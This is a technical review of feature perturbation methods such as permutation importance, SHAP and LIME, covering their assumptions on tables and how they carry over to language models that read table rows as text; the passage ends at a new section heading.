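# Applying feature perturbation methods from supervised learning to text and large language models

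## Perturbation methods on tables and what they assume

Feature perturbation methods explain a predictive model by changing its inputs and recording how the output changes. Researchers developed most of them for tabular data, in which each row describes one case, such as a patient or a house, and each column holds one kind of measurement. Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001, and Jerome Friedman published partial dependence plots in the same year. LIME followed in 2016 and SHAP in 2017. Variance-based sensitivity analysis is older and comes from the study of computer simulations. Anyone who can send a model inputs and read its outputs can apply these methods, which makes them attractive for text classifiers and large language models, whose internals are hard to interpret and, in commercial products, often secret.

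Perturbation methods were developed for supervised learning, in which an algorithm fits a model to examples with known answers. Each example pairs an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ with a target $y$, such as a description of a house with its price. The fitted model $f$ turns a new input into a prediction $f(x)$, and a loss function $L(y, f(x))$ measures how far the prediction is from the target. The usual loss for numerical targets is squared error, $(y - f(x))^2$.

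A feature is a part of the input that the analyst changes as a unit. In a table, it is nearly always a column. A perturbation is a change to one or more features, made to see how the output responds. The explained score is a single number, computed from the model's output, whose changes the analyst wants to explain. It is the loss in permutation importance and normally the prediction in the other methods below. An importance score is the number a method assigns to a feature to express its effect on the explained score.

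### Permutation importance

Suppose an analyst wants to know how much a model's accuracy depends on one column. The procedure is to shuffle that column, leave the other columns and the trained model alone, and measure how much the loss rises:

$$VI_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[L\big(y_i, f(x_i^{\pi,j})\big) - L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big)\right]$$

Here $x_i^{\pi,j}$ is row $i$ with its entry in column $j$ replaced by the one the shuffle $\pi$ put there. Shuffling preserves the column's distribution, since the values are the same, but breaks the column's link to the target and to the other columns.

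Four rows are enough to do this by hand. Let the target be $y = x_1$, let the model be $f(x) = x_1$ (a perfect model), and let $x_1$ take the values 1, 2, 3, 4. A second column, $x_2$, can hold anything at all. Before any shuffling the mean squared error is 0. Now swap adjacent rows of $x_1$, 1 with 2 and 3 with 4:

| Row | $y$ | $x_1$ after the swap | Prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
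| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The mean squared error goes from 0 to 1, so this shuffle gives $x_1$ an importance of 1. Shuffling $x_2$ changes no predictions, so the error stays at 0 and $x_2$ gets an importance of 0.

The value of 1 is specific to this shuffle. Reversing the column to 4, 3, 2, 1 gives squared errors of 9, 1, 1 and 9, which average 5. The mean over all 24 possible orders is 2.5. This matches a formula in *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) for linear models fitted by least squares. Summed over rows, the expected importance is $2\hat\beta_j^2\sum_i (x_{ij}-\bar x_j)^2$, where $\hat\beta_j$ is the feature's coefficient. Here that is $2 \times 1 \times 5 = 10$, or 2.5 per row. In practice, people shuffle several times and average the results.

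In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) use a ratio instead of Breiman's difference. They divide the expected loss after switching the feature's values between independent cases by the ordinary expected loss. A ratio of 1 means the model doesn't rely on the feature, and a ratio of 2 means that scrambling the feature doubles the loss. (The ratio is undefined in the four-row example because the ordinary loss is zero.) They call the ratio "model reliance" rather than importance, which helps prevent the common mistake of applying the score beyond the one fixed model it describes. Another equally accurate model may rely on quite different columns.

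A high score also doesn't imply that a feature is statistically associated with the target. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) analyse a case in which the first column mixes signal and noise, $x_1 = z + \eta$, the second records only the noise, $x_2 = \eta$, and the target is the signal, $y = z$. On its own, $x_2$ is useless for predicting $y$, but the model $x_1 - x_2$ recovers $y$ exactly because the subtraction cancels the noise. Shuffling $x_2$ makes the predictions wrong, so $x_2$ gets a positive score. Wilming and colleagues count this as a failure because their definition requires an important feature to be statistically associated with the target. For an analyst who wants to know which features the model uses, the positive score is correct, because the model does use $x_2$.

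### Partial dependence and individual curves

Permutation importance gives a magnitude but no direction or shape. To see whether predictions rise or fall with a feature, the analyst writes the same value $v$ into column $j$ of every row, averages the predictions, and repeats this for a range of values:

$$PD_j(v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_i^{v,j})$$

The resulting curve is the partial dependence plot. Drawing a separate curve $f(x_i^{v,j})$ for each row $i$ instead of averaging gives individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which show how the prediction for a single case would change.

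Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed the individual curves because the average can hide almost everything. They simulated 1,000 observations from

$$Y = 0.2X_1 - 5X_2 + 10X_2\,\mathbb{1}_{X_3 \ge 0} + \text{noise},$$

with all three features uniform between −1 and 1. The slope of $X_2$ is −5 when $X_3$ is negative and +5 otherwise. They fitted boosted decision trees to the data and plotted the partial dependence of the predictions on $X_2$. The curve was roughly flat, as if $X_2$ did not matter. The individual curves fell into two bundles, one climbing and one descending. Housing data from Boston gave a milder version of the same thing: the average curve for the age of homes was nearly flat, while predicted prices tended to rise with age in districts with larger homes and to fall in districts with smaller ones.

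Both cases involve an interaction, which is the difference between the features' joint effect and the sum of their separate effects. In the simulation, $X_2$ has an effect only in combination with $X_3$.

### LIME and Shapley values

Often the question concerns a single prediction, for example why a model turned down this loan application. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, answers it by fitting a simple model to the complicated one in the neighbourhood of one input. The analyst first describes the input $x$ as a list of components that can be present (1) or absent (0). The program then draws many random copies with some components switched off, runs the model on each copy, gives more weight to copies that stay close to the original, and fits a linear model $g$ to the results:

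$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g}\ \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $z'$ is the string of ones and zeros, $z$ is the corresponding input in the model's own format, $D$ is a distance, and $\Omega$ is a penalty that keeps the non-zero coefficients few enough for a person to read. Each coefficient estimates how much a component's presence raises the prediction near this input.

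In one demonstration of LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues used text represented as a table, with a column for each word in the vocabulary. A classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94% of held-out posts. For the post they examined, LIME gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the collection that could not be detected from its accuracy on held-out posts.

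The Shapley value has a different origin, in Lloyd Shapley's work of 1953 on how to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. The features become the players and the prediction becomes the payoff. Write $v(S)$ for the explained score when only the features in the set $S$ are present. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

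where $F$ is the set of all features. The bracket is the change that feature $i$ makes when it joins the set $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. So $\phi_i$ is the feature's average added effect over every order in which the features could enter.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) on this formula by setting $v(S)$ to the model's expected prediction given the values of the features in $S$. They considered explanations that give each feature one number, and proved that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions together:

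- The scores add up to the prediction, $f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i$, where $\phi_0$ is the average prediction. Lundberg and Lee call this local accuracy.
- A feature that is missing from the input gets a score of zero.
- If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every context, its score does not fall.

For a linear model with independent features, the sum simplifies to $\phi_i = w_i(x_i - E[x_i])$, the coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its average. Otherwise, the number of sets to evaluate doubles with each extra feature and passes a million at twenty features. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP reduces the work by sampling. Like LIME, it fits a weighted linear regression, but it gives a copy with $s$ of its $M$ components present the weight $(M-1)/\big(\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)\big)$, which is largest for copies that keep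 almost all or almost none of their components. With that weighting, and without LIME's complexity penalty, the regression coefficients are the Shapley values. LIME's weights are a matter of judgement, and Lundberg and Lee show that its scores can therefore violate the first or third condition.

The formula does not specify how to represent an "absent" feature, and most models cannot run with a blank in the input. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish three conventions. The marginal convention replaces the feature with its values from other rows, whatever the rest of the row contains. The conditional convention uses only values that are plausible given the features still present. The fixed-reference convention always inserts the same value, such as zero or the column's mean. The marginal and conditional conventions agree when the features are independent,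 but otherwise generally give different Shapley values for the same prediction. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional version, then assume independence and calculate the marginal one to make the computation feasible. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that anyone who publishes scores should also publish the convention used. That seems right, and it matters even more for text, where the conventions differ more.

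### Variance-based sensitivity analysis

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol', answer a question about many inputs at once: when all the features vary together, what share of the variation in the output comes from each? If the features are independent, the output splits into a constant, a function of each feature alone, a function of each pair, and so on up to all $d$ features, and the variances of these pieces add up to the total variance. Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, who adapted the method to image and text models, work with two indices for each feature:

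$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(E[f(X)\mid X_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(f(X))}, \qquad S_{T_i} = \frac{E\big[\mathrm{Var}(f(X)\mid X_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(X))}$$

The first-order index $S_i$ is the share of the variance that feature $i$ explains by itself. The total index $S_{T_i}$ is the share that would remain, on average, if all features except $i$ (written $X_{\sim i}$) were fixed, so it includes every interaction involving $i$. The difference between the two indices measures those interactions. In Goldstein and colleagues' formula, for instance, $X_2$ has a first-order index of 0 and a total index of almost 1.

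In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) prove that for squared error, a perfect model and independent features, permutation importance equals twice the total index before division by the variance. This holds in the four-row example, where the variance of 1, 2, 3, 4 is 1.25 and the average importance over all shuffles was 2.5.

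### Correlated columns and extrapolation

The columns of real tables are rarely independent. All the methods above build artificial rows by combining values from different sources, and when columns depend on one another, some of these rows describe things that do not exist. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model whose inputs include pregnancy and gender. Measuring the importance of pregnancy by shuffling requires evaluating the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. The model returns a prediction for the pregnant men, but nothing in the training data constrained that prediction. Such a row is an out-of-distribution input, one unlike those the model was trained on, and a prediction for it is an extrapolation.

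To measure how much harm this does, Hooker and Mentch simulated data with known feature importances. The target was a weighted sum of ten features, each uniform between 0 and 1, plus a little noise. The first five features had a coefficient of 1, and the other five had coefficients of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. They drew 2,000 observations, fitted a random forest, a neural network with 20 hidden units and a linear model, ranked the features by permutation importance, and repeated this 50 times. With independent features, the ranking was correct for all three models. Then they correlated $x_1$ and $x_2$ at 0.9 and changed nothing else. For the random forests and neural networks, these two features now ranked above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, which have the same coefficient, and frequently above $x_9$, which has a larger one. The ranking for the linear models remained correct.

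A smaller experiment isolates the mechanism in forests. The target is $x_1$ plus noise, and $x_2$ is irrelevant but correlated with $x_1$ at 0.9, so the training points cluster along the diagonal of a square. Close to the diagonal, the forest's predictions depend on $x_1$ alone. In the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low, a tree can only average training points from one end of the diagonal or the other, depending on where its splits fall, so predictions there also vary with $x_2$. Shuffling $x_2$ scatters the test points over the whole square, including these corners, so the irrelevant feature gets a positive score. Neural networks show a different symptom. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 of them on such data and found that their predictions disagreed more the further a point lay from the diagonal.

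The result for neural networks is less certain than the one for forests. Borgonovo and colleagues reran the ten-feature test with their own software, and the scores of the correlated pair rose for the random forest but barely changed for the neural network or the linear model. Their network explained about 99% of the variance in new data and their forest about 85%. A network that has learned a linear function almost perfectly probably also continues it in a straight line into regions without data. If so, the type of model matters less than how the particular fitted model behaves in those regions.

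Their analysis of the Boston housing data supports that reading, because the most accurate of their three models, a linear regression with interaction terms, produced the least plausible importance scores. Its permutation importance for one zoning variable was about 220, and fell to 0.72 once they restricted the shuffling to realistic values. SHAP also gave implausible results. On a scale where the average house is worth 22.5, one house had a market value of 8.8 and a predicted value of 6.0, yet its property tax rate received a SHAP value of 448. The calculation had used artificial houses with predicted values as low as −1,000.

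Hooker and Mentch recommend two kinds of remedy. The first is to refit the model without the feature, or with a shuffled version of it, and measure how much accuracy drops. The refitted model then makes predictions only for the sort of data it was trained on. The second is conditional permutation, which replaces a value only with values that are plausible given the rest of the row. To do this, Borgonovo and colleagues first transform the columns to a normal distribution, so that no new value falls outside the observed range. They then predict each column from the others, shuffle the prediction errors, and add them back to the predictions. In Hooker and Mentch's simulation, refitting and conditional permutation ranked the features in the same order. On a real table of hourly bicycle rentals with 14 features, temperature looked important under the standard permutation score but quite unimportant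 when the model was refitted after the shuffle.

Refitting requires an extra round of training for every feature, and conditional permutation requires a second model that predicts each column from the rest. Both also change the question being answered. Refitting measures what the learning algorithm can do without the column, using a new model rather than the one that needed explaining. Conditional permutation measures only the information that a feature adds to the others. In the ten-feature test, with the correlation at 0.9, the exact conditional importance of $x_1$ is about 0.03 and that of $x_3$ about 0.18, although the formula multiplies both features by 1. These figures are useful for deciding which column to stop collecting, but they would mislead someone who wants to know how the formula uses $x_1$.

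An option that takes less computation is to check first whether extrapolation is a problem. *TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) proposes such a check for random forests. Each tree in a forest predicts by averaging the training rows that share a leaf (an end point of its branches) with the new row, so the average distance from the new row to those training rows shows how far the forest is extrapolating. Foote and Krizanc add a column of random numbers to the table before training. Because this column is independent of all the others, shuffling it gives a baseline distance. They then shuffle each real feature, compare its distances with the baseline row by row, and compute a p-value by randomly swapping the "real" and "baseline" labels within each pair. A low p-value suggests that the permutation score is unreliable.

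On simulated tables with eight features and 500 rows, the test gave p-values of 0.0001 to 0.0002 for two features correlated at 0.75, and median p-values well above 0.5 for the independent features. It also detected a pair that was dependent but uncorrelated, the sine and cosine of the same angle. Weak correlations of 0.25 gave p-values in between, and in that simulation they had inflated the importance scores only slightly. For text, the test has two drawbacks. It needs the leaves of a forest, and it stops working as the number of features grows towards the hundreds, because all distances become similar in high dimensions. Foote and Krizanc compress the table first (they used seven combined features for 630 genes), which helps only if the reader can still interpret the combinations.

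### From rows to text

A large language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and returns a probability for each token in its vocabulary to come next; *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) sets this out formally. Mindful Modeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* uses the example "Is this the Krusty Krab?", which splits into eight tokens. The most probable next token is "No", with a probability of about 36%, or a log-probability (the logarithm of the probability) of about −1.02. To write a longer answer, the model appends a token to the text and predicts again, so the tokens it has already written, called the generated prefix, influence the rest. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of next-token probabilities, $P(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \prod_i P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$, a factorisation that *Foundations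 of Large Language Models* (2025) takes as its starting point. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Most systems instead sample, drawing each token at random, with a temperature setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains. Top-k and top-p sampling discard improbable tokens before the draw, because a single implausible token can derail everything after it, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

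Mindful Modeler concludes that a language model is just a classifier with a very large number of classes, so perturbation methods should apply to it, and in principle they do. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) places 26 existing methods in one framework. All of them remove features, but they differ in the model behaviour they analyse and in how they summarise each feature's influence. The framework is not specific to tables, but the methods as practised on tables rely on six assumptions, each of which needs to be tested on text.

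1. The columns are fixed. Column 3 holds the same kind of information in every row, so shuffling it makes sense, and so does averaging its scores over rows. The third word of one letter has no particular relation to the third word of another.

2. Sensible replacement values exist. A table supplies them from its other rows, and even then the result can be a pregnant man. Deleting or exchanging a word can leave a sentence that nobody would write.

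3. The output is one number. A price or a class probability qualifies as it stands. A paragraph of generated text does not, and the analyst has to choose a number to represent it.

4. The output is repeatable. A fitted regression returns the same prediction for the same row every time, so any change after a perturbation is due to the perturbation. With sampling, the answer can change when the input has not.

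5. Queries are cheap. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest with 5,000 perturbed copies in under three seconds on a laptop. Sobol indices for ten features, at a typical 1,000 samples, take 12,000 model runs. Mindful Modeler puts Shapley values for a single output token at a couple of hundred calls or more, and a longer answer needs a fresh set of scores for every token in it.

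6. A sum can summarise the effects. LIME fits a sum, and Shapley values add up to the prediction by construction, whether or not the model works additively. Flat average curves have already shown what such a summary can lose with three columns. In "not bad", the effect of "bad" depends on the word before it, and ordinary prose is full of such pairs.

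## Explaining a language model that reads a table row as text

Perturbation methods transfer most easily to a language model that does the job of a tabular classifier. The analyst writes each row into a prompt as a list of names and values and asks for a probability. A loan application might become:

```
Loan Amount: 12000
Term: 36 months
Interest Rate: 11.5
Installment: 395.71
Grade: B
Sub-grade: B4
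```

A table row written as text still has its columns, other rows can still supply replacement values, and the output is one number. The SHAP software needs only a function that takes a row and returns a probability, and that function can build a prompt, send it to a language model and read the number out of the reply. The same function is enough for a partial dependence plot. Researchers use the term "serialisation" for converting rows into text, and *TabLLM* (2022) compared several templates for it, including a plain list like this one.

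### Running SHAP on prompts

AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, applied SHAP in this way to three financial tasks:

- Which of 7,027 Polish companies would go bankrupt within a year? The models saw 20 financial ratios for each company, and 3.9% of the companies failed.
- Which of 79,206 loans would the borrowers repay in full? There were 21 features, 12 of them numerical, and 80.3% of the loans were repaid.
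- Which of 23,001 licensed finance employees in Hong Kong would not have their licence renewed in the following month? There were 15 features, and 2.1% of the licences lapsed.

They used four small open models: Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. All were zero-shot, with no solved examples and no training on the table. For each combination of dataset and model, they explained the model's predictions for 250 rows.

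To get replacement values for absent features, AlMarri and colleagues sorted the rows into five clusters and used the centre of each cluster as a background point. Their estimation method, the permutation explainer, puts the features in a random order and starts from a prompt that contains only background values. It then switches the features to the real row's values one at a time and credits each change in the probability to the feature just switched. With 21 features, one pass takes 22 prompts: the starting point and one after each switch. Four random orders and five background points give

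$$4 \times (21 + 1) \times 5 = 440$$

calls to explain one loan. For Kernel SHAP, AlMarri and colleagues estimate the cost as the number of background points times the square of the number of features, $5 \times 21^2 = 2{,}205$ calls. At 440 calls each, 250 loans take 110,000 calls, and all twelve combinations of dataset and model take about 1.3 million.

Both estimates are probably too low. According to the documentation of the SHAP library, the permutation explainer goes through each order forwards and then backwards, which doubles the count to 880 calls per loan and 220,000 for 250 loans. It can skip a call when a background value equals the real one. Under SHAP's default settings, the kernel method samples $2 \times 21 + 2{,}048 = 2{,}090$ sets of features, which takes 10,450 calls with five background points, so the permutation explainer still needs far fewer calls. With the backward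 pass, a single order also gives exact SHAP values for any model whose features interact only in pairs.

### Stated directions and SHAP values

AlMarri and colleagues also asked each model whether each feature would have a positive, neutral or negative impact on the classification. This prompt named the task and the feature but contained no row. A second version also asked for a brief explanation. To get a direction from SHAP, they correlated the SHAP values of each of the 47 numerical features in the three datasets with the feature's own values. They counted a correlation above 0.1 as positive, one below −0.1 as negative, and anything in between as neutral.

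| Model | Mean ROC-AUC | Agreement, direction only | Agreement, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.637 | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.614 | 28.9% | 37.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.551 | 25.0% | 29.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.526 | 45.6% | 47.2% |

ROC-AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. Picking one of the three directions at random would agree with SHAP 33% of the time. Gemma did clearly better than chance, and Qwen did no better. With only 47 features per model, small differences mean little. Asking for an explanation added four matches for Gemma, three for Qwen, two for Mistral and none for Llama, whose average rose only because it weights the three datasets equally.

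AlMarri and colleagues conclude that zero-shot models cannot identify a feature's impact on the classification. Their comparison is too loose to support this, because the model's answer is a general statement about a feature name, while the SHAP direction is a correlation over 250 particular rows. If both very low and very high values of a ratio raise the predicted risk of bankruptcy, the correlation can be close to zero, and the feature then counts as neutral even if it strongly affects the prediction. A feature with tiny SHAP values can also have a correlation near 1. The question is ambiguous too. Bankruptcy is the positive class, so a "positive" impact of profit could mean that profit makes bankruptcy more likely or that it is good for the company. A fairer test would ask the model about a specific change to a specific row, and then make that change.

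The explanation they offer for the mismatch is incomplete too. They suggest that the models' statements reflect associations with words such as "profit" and "cash", while SHAP captures relationships specific to the dataset. But a zero-shot model has never seen the dataset. Its predictions also rest on what it associates with the names and values in the prompt, so the puzzle is why the same associations produce one direction in the statement and another in the predictions. (Whether a language model can describe a different model is a separate question. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, asked for the feature rankings of separately trained credit models, and found little alignment unless the prompt supplied the ranking.)

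### The comparison with LightGBM

AlMarri and colleagues also compared the language models' SHAP values with those of LightGBM, which fits boosted decision trees to training data. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Averaged over the four language models, tau was 0.04 for bankruptcy, 0.15 for loans and −0.19 for licences. The direction of the effect matched for 55% to 60% of features.

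SHAP describes the model it is run on, so different SHAP values for these models do not show that SHAP failed. Only one of the models learned from the table. The language models also predicted poorly. On the licence task, Llama and Qwen had ROC-AUCs of 0.44 and 0.43, which is worse than guessing. The SHAP values of a model that is nearly guessing should look unlike those of a model that has learned the task, so a close match would have been more suspicious.

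A companion study, *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025), looks more closely at the loans. It trained LightGBM on 80% of about 396,000 loans from the lending platform LendingClub and tested it on the rest, where it reached a ROC-AUC of 0.73. With no training examples, Gemma-2-9B reached 0.67, Llama-3.1-8B 0.65 and Qwen-2.5-7B 0.61. Averaging LightGBM with Gemma gave 0.70, so Gemma added nothing to LightGBM's performance. Both studies use the same public loan data, so neither independently confirms the other.

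The companion study reports a "strong overlap" among the most important features, which is compatible with a tau near zero because the overlap concerns which features rank near the top, while tau measures whether they rank in the same order. For the ten features in the published comparison, LightGBM and Gemma put 21 pairs in the same order and 20 in the opposite order (the rest are ties). Much of the difference comes from two columns that carry nearly the same information, the grade (such as B) and the sub-grade (such as B4), which contains the grade. Both models rely heavily on this risk rating by the lender, but LightGBM relies mainly on the sub-grade (importance 0.062, against 0.013 for the grade), while Gemma relies more on the grade (0.079, against 0.046 for the sub-grade).

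Higher interest rates went with a higher predicted chance of repayment in LightGBM, but a lower one in all three language models. The language models' result matches common sense, since lenders charge risky borrowers more. LightGBM's result is not necessarily a mistake, because once the sub-grade has accounted for most of the risk, the interest rate's remaining effect may well be in the opposite direction.

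The stated directions agreed with the SHAP values better here than in the first study, but AlMarri and colleagues show only two features. For the ratio of debt to income, the stated direction in all three models was that a higher ratio makes repayment less likely. The SHAP values matched this in two of the models, but in Gemma high ratios raised the prediction. For the sub-grade, the stated directions matched the SHAP values in all three models.

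Training a language model on the table probably brings its feature ranking closer to a tree model's. In *TabSHAP*, Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Its feature ranking had a rank correlation of about 0.65 with that of XGBoost, another program for boosted trees. This evidence is only suggestive, because the datasets and scoring method differ from those of AlMarri and colleagues. The fine-tuned model still gave more weight than XGBoost to features rich in words, such as occupation and education, and less to exact numbers, such as hours worked per week.

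### Impossible rows

Serialisation does not prevent the extrapolation that correlated columns cause. In this section's example loan, the instalment follows from the amount, the term and the interest rate. If SHAP replaces the loan amount with a background value of 30,000 and leaves the other columns unchanged, the prompt describes a borrower who repays a loan of 30,000 in 36 instalments of 395.71, or about 14,250 in total. Replacing the grade can produce a loan with grade G and sub-grade B4. In the licence data, an employee's shortest tenure can end up longer than the average one.

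The background points may also be impossible. According to its documentation, interpret-community's *interpret_community.common.gpu_kmeans* module, a version of SHAP's clustering routine, rounds each column of a cluster's centre to the nearest value in the data. The resulting row can combine real values that cannot occur together. A decision tree processes such a row like any other, but a language model may detect the contradiction, and its answer could then change because of the contradiction rather than the new value.

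Chaudhary and colleagues avoid invented values by deleting the whole field, including its name, so "age:50" disappears from the prompt. They measure how much the probabilities of the possible answers change, and score each feature by comparing sampled prompts that contain it with sampled prompts that don't. Deleting fields in order of these scores lowered the model's confidence faster than deleting them at random or in XGBoost's order. This test somewhat favours the method because it deletes fields the same way the scoring does. The scores also don't show whether a feature raises or lowers an answer's probability, and the final normalisation always sets the lowest score to zero. Deletion avoids contradictory inputs but can leave rows with half their fields missing, which are unlike the training data of a model fine-tuned on complete rows.

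### Names, order and format

Column names and order, which only organize an ordinary table, become part of the model's input when a row is written into a prompt. Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025), in *Robustness is Important*, measured their effect with artificial data in which the target was a weighted sum of ten variables plus noise. They gave GPT-4o-mini solved examples in the prompt and recorded its average error. Renaming the variables from "X0", "X1" and so on to "First_Variable", "Second_Variable" and so on changed the error by 82% in the worst case, although neither set of names means anything. Reordering the columns changed it by up to 12%, whereas reordering changed a random forest's error by 0.01%.

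Randomness in the model's output doesn't explain these differences. Liu and colleagues ran each prompt setting twice without changes and compared the shifts in predictions between the identical runs with the shifts after a change. In all but two settings, the change shifted predictions significantly more ($p < 0.001$). This happened even where the average error hardly changed, so an analyst who checks only accuracy would miss it. With 20 examples in the prompt and normally distributed variables, reordering the columns changed the error by only 0.08% because the shifts in individual predictions cancelled out.

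GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and newer ones can be less sensitive to formatting. In *Large Language Models as Universal Predictors?* (2025), GPT-5 performed about equally well on a small medical table in several formats, while DeepSeek did noticeably better with JSON, a format that labels every value. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 whole tables as text. The model could find and copy the right column among 60 others, and rounding the numbers made no difference. But its accuracy fell as the number of columns grew, while the accuracy of the eight conventional methods they tested did not.

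Order still matters for some recent models. *The Power of Order* (2026) reports that randomly shuffling a table's rows and columns is sometimes enough to worsen answers to questions about it. One possible reason is that shuffling moves related parts of the table away from each other. *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve* (2026) found that models recover a relation more reliably when the format keeps its parts close together. Shuffling may also undo a sensible column order chosen by people, which *Large Scale Transfer Learning for Tabular Data via Language Modeling* (2024) proposes as the reason a model trained on tables did slightly worse after a column shuffle.

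SHAP cannot detect any of these effects by itself, because it keeps the names, order and format the same in every prompt. A column may get a high score because of its values, its name or its place at the top of the list. AlMarri and colleagues suggest anonymising the names and varying the order to find out which, but did not run either test.

Anonymising column names must remove their meaning without changing anything else. *TabLLM* tested leaving the names out and attaching each name to the wrong column. Leaving the names out also changes the format. Wrong names can mislead the model, so a drop in accuracy may reflect the harm they do rather than the value of the correct names. *Beyond Correctness* (Sheem, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separated these two effects by also testing neutral names, with the values and layout unchanged. On a credit dataset, ROC-AUC was 0.066 higher with the correct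 names than with wrong ones, but no higher than with neutral ones. On a bank dataset, it was slightly higher with wrong names than with the correct ones, but 0.089 higher with the correct names than with neutral ones.

Neutral names have effects of their own. Sheem and colleagues tried 24 ways of assigning generic labels to the columns. For four of nine datasets, the estimated benefit of the real names was positive under some assignments and negative under others, although only one of these sign changes was statistically clear. Trying several assignments is therefore better than relying on one.

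The analyst can then run SHAP again with the neutral names and compare the scores. If a column's importance disappears, the model needed the name to use the value. That isn't necessarily a fault, because a zero-shot model that reads "f7: 0.34" has almost no means of telling what the number measures. In Sheem and colleagues' tests, the real names raised ROC-AUC by 0.088 on average when the model had no labelled examples, but by only 0.007 when it had 512. Neutral names are therefore a good diagnostic for a zero-shot model but a poor remedy for bias, although AlMarri and colleagues propose them for that purpose. They also leave the words inside the values unchanged, such as "wedding" as the purpose of a loan.

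To test whether column order affects the SHAP scores, the analyst shuffles the columns once, uses that order for every prompt in a SHAP run, and repeats the run with other orders. Changing the order within a run would mix its effect with the effects of the features. It makes sense to compare the predictions alone first, because ten orders for 250 rows take 2,500 calls, while one SHAP run on the loans takes about 220,000. If the predictions change a lot, SHAP scores from a single order aren't worth reporting. If they stay the same, the scores may still differ, because SHAP also depends on the model's answers to prompts that mix real and background values. Checking for this requires at least one full run with a different order.

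## Choosing which output to explain

A classifier gives each class a probability, so the obvious score to explain is the probability or log-probability of the class it picked. A text generator produces a new probability distribution for every token it writes. Even eight input tokens and six output tokens give 48 importance scores, one for each input-output pair, as Mindful Modeler notes. Few of these scores are useful. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024) point out in *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* that function words often don't depend on earlier words in any meaningful way, so a person has to pick the tokens worth explaining. With random sampling, the text to explain can also differ from run to run.

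The analyst can get back to a single number by scoring one token, scoring a complete answer word for word, comparing a newly generated answer with the original, or reducing each new answer to a label.

### One token

Suppose a bank gives a language model a letter from a loan applicant and tells it to answer "Yes" or "No". The model first computes a raw score $z_k$, the logit, for each token $k$ in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

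$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \log p_k = z_k - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The last term depends on every token in the vocabulary. If a sentence in the letter raises the logit of "Yes" by 1 and the logit of "No" by 2, the probability of "Yes" can fall. The logit alone is therefore a poor score for a decision. When only two answers matter, the difference $z_{\text{Yes}} - z_{\text{No}}$ works well. It equals $\log(p_{\text{Yes}}/p_{\text{No}})$ and doesn't depend on how much probability goes to other tokens.

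Probabilities and log-probabilities emphasise different changes. Falls from 0.90 to 0.80 and from 0.11 to 0.01 are the same size in probability, but the second is about twenty times larger in log-probability (2.40 against 0.12). Someone who cares how many loans the model approves should probably use the probability.

One-token scores fail when the model doesn't begin with its answer. If it starts with "Based on the letter", the probability of "Yes" as the first token is close to zero before and after every perturbation. Variants such as "Yes" and "yes" can be separate tokens, so the analyst should add up their probabilities.

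### A fixed answer

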